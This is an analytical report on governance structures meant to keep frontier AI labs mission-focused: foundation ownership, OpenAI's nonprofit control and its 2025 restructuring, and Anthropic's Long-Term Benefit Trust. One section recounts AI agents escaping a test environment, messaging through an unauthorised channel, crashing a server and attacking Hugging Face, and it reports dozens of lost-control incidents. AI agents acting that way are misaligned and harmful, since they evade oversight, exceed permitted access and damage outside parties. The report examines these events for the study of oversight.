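- The limit does not cover a business that gets at least 95% of its income from passive sources, such as dividends and rent. A lab sells services, so this would not apply.
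- A foundation may own all of a company's voting stock if it did not buy the stock, the company pays over its net operating income within 120 days of the year's end, and both meet rules on independence and loans. Outside investors could not have votes, and the lab would struggle to keep its earnings for computing power.

The limit applies to private foundations, not to public charities, which must generally draw support from a wider range of sources. Nonprofit holding companies, for example, control many American hospitals. A lab's nonprofit could therefore keep a controlling stake as long as it qualified as a public charity.

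Even then, it would lack the legal setting of Danish foundations. Danish law treats owning and developing a company as a worthwhile purpose in itself, and an agency supervises foundations that do so. Thomsen argues that the United States and Britain would need similar laws, including a ban on gifts back to the founder's family, before the model could spread safely.

### Would the model suit a frontier lab?

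Foundation ownership is a stronger constraint than a charter clause or a veto share, partly because the foundation can keep its majority through years of dilution. Danish foundations have controlled some large companies for generations without ruining them, and the Carlsberg Foundation has done so since 1882. This is evidence against the common fear that guardians whom nobody can dismiss will ruin a company.

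Most of the foundations studied had an easier job than a lab's foundation would. Under its charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, the Hempel Foundation must first continue and develop the founder's companies, and it gives to charity from what is left. A foundation with that purpose rarely has to choose between its mission and its company's success. A lab's foundation might have to cancel the lab's most profitable product for the sake of its mission, and the studies contain almost no evidence of how foundations behave when faced with such a choice.

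The financing evidence applies even less well to frontier AI labs. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies with a solid equity base and enough cash flow to fund much of their own growth. A Danish-style foundation could not cover losses on OpenAI's scale, because its main asset is the company and its main income is the company's dividends. The foundation could let the lab sell low-vote shares to outsiders, but no study here shows what return investors would require from a foundation-controlled company that is not yet profitable.

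Foundation ownership would best suit a lab that already earns enough to finance its growth, but by then its investors probably have the right to block the change. A lab that wants this structure should therefore give the foundation its high-vote shares before the first funding round.

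## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its investors

OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge before they took money from investors. In 2025, the company gave up part of that structure to satisfy investors but kept another part because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

### A nonprofit board and a capped-profit company

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit's board had management-level control of the subsidiary, so it could make business decisions itself as well as choose the executives. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the later restructuring. The mission took priority over profit in every decision, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board.

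The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Microsoft, which became the main investor, supplied computing power in exchange for extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI.

Investors also accepted a profit cap. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $10 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $9 billion. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower caps in later rounds, but it has never published the full terms.

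### What the cap cost an investor

A cap of 100 times sounds generous, but it can remove most of the value of a venture bet. Suppose an investor expects one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Return without a cap | Return with a cap of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme success | 1% | 1,000 times the stake | 100 times |
| Ordinary success | 9% | 10 times | 10 times |
| Failure | 90% | Nothing | Nothing |

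Without the cap, the expected return is

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.09 × 10 = 10.9 times the stake

and with it,

0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.9 times the stake

The cap takes effect in only one case in a hundred, yet it removes 83% of the expected return. If the investment takes ten years to pay off, the expected return works out to about 27% a year without the cap (10.9 times the investment) and about 6.6% with it (1.9 times). Ordinary American shares have returned more than 6.6% a year over the long run, with far less risk.

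OpenAI could not have fixed this by selling shares more cheaply. At half the price, the investor gets twice as many shares, so ordinary success pays 20 times the stake, but extreme success still pays only 100 times. The expected return rises to 2.8. At a tenth of the price, both kinds of success pay 100 times the stake and the expected return is 10, still less than the original 10.9. A discount can compensate investors for most mission locks, but not for a cap on the outcome that provides most of their expected return.

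A cap reduces expected returns much less for investors with more modest hopes. Someone who expects a 20% chance of making 50 times the stake also has an expected return of 10 times the stake, and a cap of 100 times does not reduce it. The cap also matters less as a company grows. An investor who bought at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion could make 100 times the stake only if the company became worth at least $15.7 trillion. If investors in that round objected to their cap, it was probably much lower than 100 times.

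### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of the six seats, so the other four directors were a majority. They had clear legal power to dismiss him. They owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, and investors could not vote them out.

Reuters reported on November 20 that some investors were considering suing the board. A lawsuit would have been slow and hard to win, since the investors had accepted a structure in which the mission came first. The nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity at the time, so its directors were mostly risking other people's money.

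The more serious threat came from Microsoft, which offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 90% of employees said they would go unless the board reversed its decision. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so it could have rebuilt a large part of the company outside the nonprofit's control. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

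The directors could refuse to reinstate Altman and keep control of a company with perhaps 70 employees, or they could let him return. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left, although no court had ruled against them and no shareholder had outvoted them.

The outcome depended heavily on Microsoft's offer to hire all seven hundred employees who threatened to resign, which made their threat much more credible. The board had also given staff almost no explanation, so they had little reason to put its judgment ahead of their jobs and shares. Because the later review found that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal, the episode is weak evidence about how staff would react if a board halted a model for a clear safety reason. It does show that a guardian of a company whose value lies in its staff needs their consent for its most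 drastic decisions.

### Financing that depended on restructuring

In September 2024, news outlets reported that Altman planned to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. OpenAI soon closed a $6.6 billion funding round (The Markup, 2025). According to press reports at the time, the investment would turn into debt if the company had not converted to a for-profit within two years. OpenAI would then have had to repay the money with interest while still losing money.

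SoftBank set a larger penalty and an earlier deadline. In April 2025, it announced an investment of up to $40 billion, some of which would come from other investors. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's structure therefore put up to $20 billion of the deal at risk, though the cost could have been smaller because other investors might have made up some of the shortfall, perhaps at a lower price.

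Investors seem to have cared more about removing the cap on their returns than about ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have done both. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science, with only the ordinary rights of a minority shareholder. In May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the caps would go. SoftBank did not withdraw, and it invested again in the $110 billion round of February 2026.

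This suggests that most of the capital cost came from the cap and the unusual securities that went with it, and that investors were willing to accept nonprofit control. But demand for AI shares was also much stronger by 2026. Investors may also have accepted nonprofit control because they thought it was weak, having decided after November 2023 that a nonprofit board would never again use it in a way that hurt them.

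OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, and this cost it one of the old structure's protections. The 2019 partnership had restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital, and the new deal lifted that restriction, as Fortune reported when the restructuring closed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* sets out the other terms:

- Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion.
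- Its access to OpenAI's models now lasts until 2032 and includes AGI. Before, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that it had developed AGI.
- An independent expert panel must now verify any such declaration.
- OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI needed cloud services anyway, and Microsoft made concessions too, so the restructuring does not account for all of this. But the nonprofit can no longer withhold AGI from OpenAI's largest investor.

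*OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, a news article on the deal, reports that the negotiations took 18 months. Delaware's review alone ran from October 9, 2024 to October 28, 2025, ending 64 days before SoftBank's deadline. That deadline probably helped the attorneys general get OpenAI to accept their conditions, since the company stood to lose up to $20 billion if it missed it.

### What the attorneys general secured

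The attorneys general of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, and California, Rob Bonta, had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because its nonprofit is registered in Delaware and operates and holds charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Each official agreed not to oppose the deal in return for commitments, but neither approved it as such. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments in most detail.

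The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a PBC called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%. The main changes were these:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
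| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board could manage it directly | Foundation alone appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Mission against profit | Mission first in every decision | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Release of models | Board could stop any release | Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No separate right |
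| State oversight | General charity law | Charity law plus specific commitments |

The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With 26% of the votes, the Foundation can protect a director if holders of a little over 7% join it. If it bought no shares in the funding round of early 2026, its stake fell to about 22%, and it would need allies with about 11%. Shareholders cannot choose the replacement, but the threat of removal could make directors more cautious about costing them money.

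Class N shares also give the Foundation vetoes like those of a golden share. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also generally needs approval to create other shares that vote for directors, and to make charter changes that would particularly harm the Foundation's rights. These protections last only while the Foundation holds Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up.

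PBC directors ordinarily have a duty to balance interests, but on safety and security decisions, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission and not shareholders' money. At the imaginary lab, directors under this rule could not count the $5 billion a year that the dangerous model would earn, but they could still argue that releasing it would benefit humanity. Ebrahim, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), points out that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety or security decision. The rule probably covers a model release, but Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

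The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, has the power to halt a release. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that, under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee intervenes.

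### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not specifically list giving up the Class N shares, though this would probably count as a change of control.

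The attorney general receives notice of proposals but cannot veto them. An attorney general who objects has to persuade the Foundation or go to court, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum. Terminating the memorandum requires both sides' written consent, so OpenAI cannot end it alone. That makes it harder to undo than a charter clause that shareholders can amend, but a future attorney general could still release OpenAI from its promises without asking anyone else.

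California also obtained ways to monitor the company. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which goes beyond the reporting duty in PBC law.

These provisions don't all concern safety. The first promise in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in California, and its opening recitals mention jobs and tax revenue. Pennsylvania's attorney general had similar local concerns about Hershey. A state official who wants a lab to stay may be less willing to impose terms that would drive it away.

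### The exchange of the cap for shares

When the caps ended, the nonprofit gave up its claim on extreme profits in return for a larger ordinary stake. Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that all the capped claims together could have paid out at most $1 trillion, that the nonprofit owned 2% of them, and that it would have received everything above that amount:

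| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these figures, the Foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.3 trillion and loses if it is worth more. Lower caps would lower this threshold. The true total of the caps is not public, so nobody outside the negotiations can calculate the threshold accurately. The table also leaves out dilution and the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

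Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit's old claim to profits above the cap might have paid nothing for decades, whereas the Foundation can sell shares now. But the cap was meant for the case where AI made a few companies extraordinarily rich, and in that case the public had the most to gain from the old claim.

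Outsiders also dispute how well anyone checked the price. In July, Fortune (2026) published a complaint that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Delaware hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, but the state's press release does not give the adviser's conclusion. California's memorandum relies partly on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

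The warrant could also affect safety decisions. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of almost 17% a year, so the Foundation loses a large payment if the company grows more slowly. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The mission-only rule forbids PBC directors to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but a Foundation director may see the warrant as money for the mission rather than as profit.

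### The dispute over the Foundation's control

Critics opposed the deal for several reasons. Meta, a competitor, had urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, arguing that it would let startups have nonprofit tax status until they began to make money. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, and asked both officials to reject the plan. The group's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

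In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no control and the attorneys general almost no oversight. Its main objection was that nearly the same people sat on both boards. If those directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them means very little, and they might even use it to protect themselves from shareholders.

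The campaign welcomed OpenAI's renewed commitment to its Charter, a published statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has not written this promise into its certificate of incorporation, so the promise does not legally bind the PBC as the mission-only rule does.

OpenAI denied that it was abandoning its mission. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Taylor argued that commercial success and the mission advance together, because a more valuable company gives the Foundation more to spend. This is true of the Foundation's grants but much less persuasive about safety, where the Foundation may have to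 make the company less valuable.

The attorneys general defended the deal by pointing to what they had changed. Jennings had wanted the safety mission to take priority over profit, the nonprofit to keep control, and the exchange to be fair to the nonprofit, and concluded that the commitments achieved this. Bonta said the commitments would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. The strongest evidence in their favour is the difference between the December 2024 plan and the final agreement. The attorneys general could not keep everything the nonprofit had held before, but they recovered most of the safety protections OpenAI had proposed to remove.

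### Musk's lawsuit and the evidence it produced

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. The case went to a federal jury in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the 2025 restructuring was proper.

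The trial still put pressure on the attorneys general. Before it ended, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence emerging in court, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

It also produced the best evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review of OpenAI's compliance, described this as encouraging but noted that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit has no influence. A guardian may get further with a narrow power it can use often than with a drastic one it can use once. This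 fits the lesson of November 2023, because a delay threatens nobody's job and gives staff little reason to leave.

Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation is supposed to check the company's safety decisions independently, even if it doesn't need its own research laboratory.

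### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's review traces how this happened. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

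The safety committee can oversee the development of models as well as their release, so these decisions fell within its remit. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A committee can review a launch with a fixed date, but it will struggle to catch dozens of small decisions engineers make during an experiment unless someone reports them.

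The same review assessed 20 commitments in the agreements. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources, and the independence of the PBC's board. It rated another partly met, one uncertain, and two too early to judge. These are the opinions of a campaign group that had opposed the deal, but the eight presumptions show that outsiders can check little of OpenAI's compliance.

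One of the group's complaints is out of date. The agreements required a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and on September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano also joined the safety committee and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. On safety, though, one strong specialist on the committee may matter more than the number of shared directors. The review also objects to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman and other leaders hold stakes.

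In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of testing models they knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (full reply in Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

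The claims rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which also apply to companies with no mission lock. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 200,000 penalties would total $500 million, or 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its November rate. Bonta's other demands matter more, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to surrender profits from the alleged violations. The state may therefore impose safety measures on the company directly, in a case where the Foundation is a defendant and not the enforcer.

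### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 8, 2026. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On December 8, Brockman again called 2027 the most likely year.

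OpenAI may not be able to wait much longer than that. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites press reports that the company was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, rather than the planned $25 billion. Its need for cash means new investors can ask for more.

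Investors cannot get votes in board elections without the Foundation's approval, which OpenAI needs to create shares with those votes, with a limited exception for acquisitions. A public listing under the present rules would therefore give public shareholders a vote on removing directors but not on electing them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. The memorandum protects the Class N powers with vetoes and notice duties, but the committee's contract is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a listing would affect it.

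A listing would also make the Foundation's shares easier to sell. Fortune noted in July that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board, because its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares. Without the stake, the Foundation's directors would have less reason to favour profit when they judge a risky model. But the Foundation would lose the votes it can use to protect the PBC's directors. The remaining shareholders could then dismiss up to a third of the board each year with two-thirds of their own votes, instead of the nine-tenths they would have needed when the Foundation held 26%.

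## Purpose trusts and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity with power over OpenAI's board, received about a quarter of the business. Anthropic gave similar power over its own board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single share with no claim on profit. The trustees gain nothing when the share price rises, so they don't have the conflict of interest that the Foundation's stake creates. But apparently only Anthropic and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees, and the company long kept many of the trust's rules private.

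### How a purpose trust differs from other guardians

In an ordinary trust, someone gives property to trustees, who must manage it for named beneficiaries. If a grandmother puts $1 million in trust for her grandchildren and the trustee gambles it away, the grandchildren can sue. Judges traditionally refused to recognise most trusts without beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce the trustees' duties. They made their main exception for charitable trusts, such as the one that controls Hershey, because an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

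A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware permits such trusts by statute and lets the founding agreement name who can enforce them. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust can be enforced against its trustees by Anthropic or by any group of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. They did not give the percentage or the period.

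| | Ordinary trust | Danish industrial foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom or what it serves | Named people | The purpose in its charter | Anthropic's public purpose, balanced with other interests |
| Main asset | Whatever the founder gave | A controlling stake in a company | One share with no claim on profit |
| Who can enforce its rules | The beneficiaries | A government agency | Anthropic and some of its stockholders |

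Only Anthropic and parties with a financial interest in it can enforce the LTBT. Suppose the imaginary lab from earlier sections has a similar trust, and its trustees do nothing while the lab prepares to release its dangerous model. The people the model endangers can't sue. If the trustees instead replace the board to stop the release, stockholders who lose money can argue in court that the trustees neglected their interests. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's earlier charter, calls the enforcement rule vague and suggests that stockholders could use it to subvert the trust. A stockholder who cared about safety could also use the rule against trustees who failed to act, but would first need a large enough stake, which would be very expensive.

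The trustees would have a good defence, because the trust's purpose includes the public, but it also includes stockholders. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances these interests as the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. The trust's purpose allows them to put safety first but doesn't require it, whereas OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests at all when they decide questions of safety.

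A trust has practical advantages over a foundation. Lawyers can create one with a private agreement, and the American limit on a private foundation's business holdings probably doesn't apply to a trust that holds shares with no economic value, because donating such shares gives the donor little to deduct from tax.

### The Class T share and the phased board seats

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021, so its investors knew about the arrangement early. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. In return, it created a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

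The trust's share of board seats was to grow in steps, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic said it chose this gradual approach because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and believed that a young company works best when few people have a say. The first reason is sensible, but the second is less convincing for a frontier lab, which may make its most important safety decisions while it is still young.

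By September 2026 the trust held 1,000 Class T shares. Anthropic then merged them into one share without changing their power. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share has no expiry date.

The share lets the trustees elect and remove directors, but it does not let them run the company. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the imaginary lab's release, trustees with the same powers would go through these steps:

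1. They learn about the model and tell the directors why they think it is dangerous.
2. The directors vote. If all four trust-appointed directors oppose the release, they outvote the other three.
3. If some of the four support it, the trustees can remove them and appoint people they expect to be more careful.
4. The new board blocks the release and, if the chief executive resists, appoints another one.

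The trustees can't order a director to vote a certain way, because directors owe their duties to the company. They have to choose directors whose judgment they trust and hope that those directors agree with them on important decisions. Choosing directors could also take weeks, which may be too slow to affect a model release that a lab can make in an afternoon.

### Notice and information

Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the charter, says these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees can't veto either, but advance notice gives them a chance to act through their directors first. Selling the model itself to another company would probably count as a transfer,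 but selling access to it through an app probably would not, so the trustees might get no formal warning of an ordinary release.

The trust's agreement with Anthropic also lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. Neither exception should allow the imaginary lab to withhold alarming test results. But part-time trustees may not know that there is something to ask for. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee automatically receives the same information as the company's directors, which is better for finding problems that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic's trustees could partly make up for this disadvantage by using their right to resources to hire full-time staff who report only to them.

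### Who the trustees are

The trust has seats for five voting trustees. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, has narrow duties that keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviews:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action
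- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the trust's chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Only Shah was still serving in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty.

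The trustees must consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive before electing a successor. The trust's designers present the one-year terms as a form of accountability, since trustees must regularly win their peers' approval. Short terms also make it easy to drop an awkward colleague without a formal removal, so a trustee who wanted to confront the company would need allies among the other trustees as well as a strong case.

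Trustees own no stake in Anthropic, but they can still have a financial interest in its goodwill. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee, but other trustees now know that a senior job there is possible. Barring trustees from taking such a job for several years after they leave the trust would remove the temptation to go easy on the company in the hope of getting one.

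In October, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that is separate from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's trustees therefore don't face the same conflict as the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who have less to give away if they block a profitable model.

### What the listing changed

The trust kept its power to fill most of the board when Anthropic went public, but investors lost the seat reserved for them. Under the September 2026 charter, the company's last before its IPO filing, preferred stockholders still elected one director.

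| | Before the listing (October 2026) | In the prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust's seats | Four of seven, one of them vacant | A majority, which means four of seven |
| Other three seats | Common stockholders elected two, preferred stockholders one | Stockholders elect all three, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes |
| Employees' special votes | None | Class E shares, with votes on a few matters |
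| Ways to overrule the trust | None in the charter without the trust's consent | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads it |

By September the charter also no longer included the rule that let the preferred stockholders' director approve some matters in place of 61% of the board, but loops thought a private agreement with investors probably still gave that director some powers.

Before the listing, the trust was entitled to appoint four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, leaving the board with three trust-appointed directors and three others. The September charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he was on the board and had no conflict of interest in the vote. He could therefore have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a risky model. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but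 a three-to-three vote would still not have been enough to dismiss him. The trustees could have changed this at any time by appointing a fourth director, but they had not done so.

After the listing, the trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus published by KSL. Controlled companies are exempt from an ordinary investor protection, the requirement that the nominations and governance committee be fully independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but its control over the board has allowed a senior manager to help oversee the company's governance.

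### Designated directors and the employee vote

In the listed company, the trustees' decisions about directors are apparently not always final, because a board committee can refer decisions about directors with "designated" status to an employee vote. Employees would vote with Class E shares, which Anthropic planned to issue to all employees except the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

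This would explain why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Suppose the trustees decide to remove a designated director who keeps approving risky releases. If the committee objects and calls a vote, and most employees side with the director, the director stays. The trustees could still use their power over other directors, so how much power they lose depends on how many directors are designated and which decisions the committee can put to a vote.

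The choice of committee also affects how much influence the founders have. If it is the nominations and governance committee, a co-founder has a say in when to appeal against the trust. If it consists only of directors whom the trust appointed, the founders would have to persuade at least some of them to appeal.

An employee vote formalises a power that staff already have, and which OpenAI's staff used in November 2023 when they threatened to resign en masse. A formal vote might be healthier than such a threat, because the trustees would have time to explain their decision, which OpenAI's board hardly did, and managers would find it much harder to resist a decision that survived the vote. Employees also know more about the models than almost any outside shareholder.

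But staff can stop a guardian more easily by voting than by resigning. Many of Anthropic's employees presumably own stock, and some might lose a large part of their savings if the trust halted an important product. They also work for the managers whom the trustees may be trying to restrain. A secret ballot would reduce the pressure from managers, but employees who own stock would still have a financial reason to vote against the trustees.

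### The failsafe

The trust's designers did not want a mistake in an untested structure to become permanent, so the original rules allowed three ways of changing the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

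Once the trustees could appoint most of the directors, they could no longer make changes with the directors alone, because they might then have been able to rewrite their own powers. The supermajority vote is the failsafe, and the required majority was to rise as the trust's power grew. Anthropic expected that it would need to adjust the structure less as it gained experience, while advances in AI would raise the stakes.

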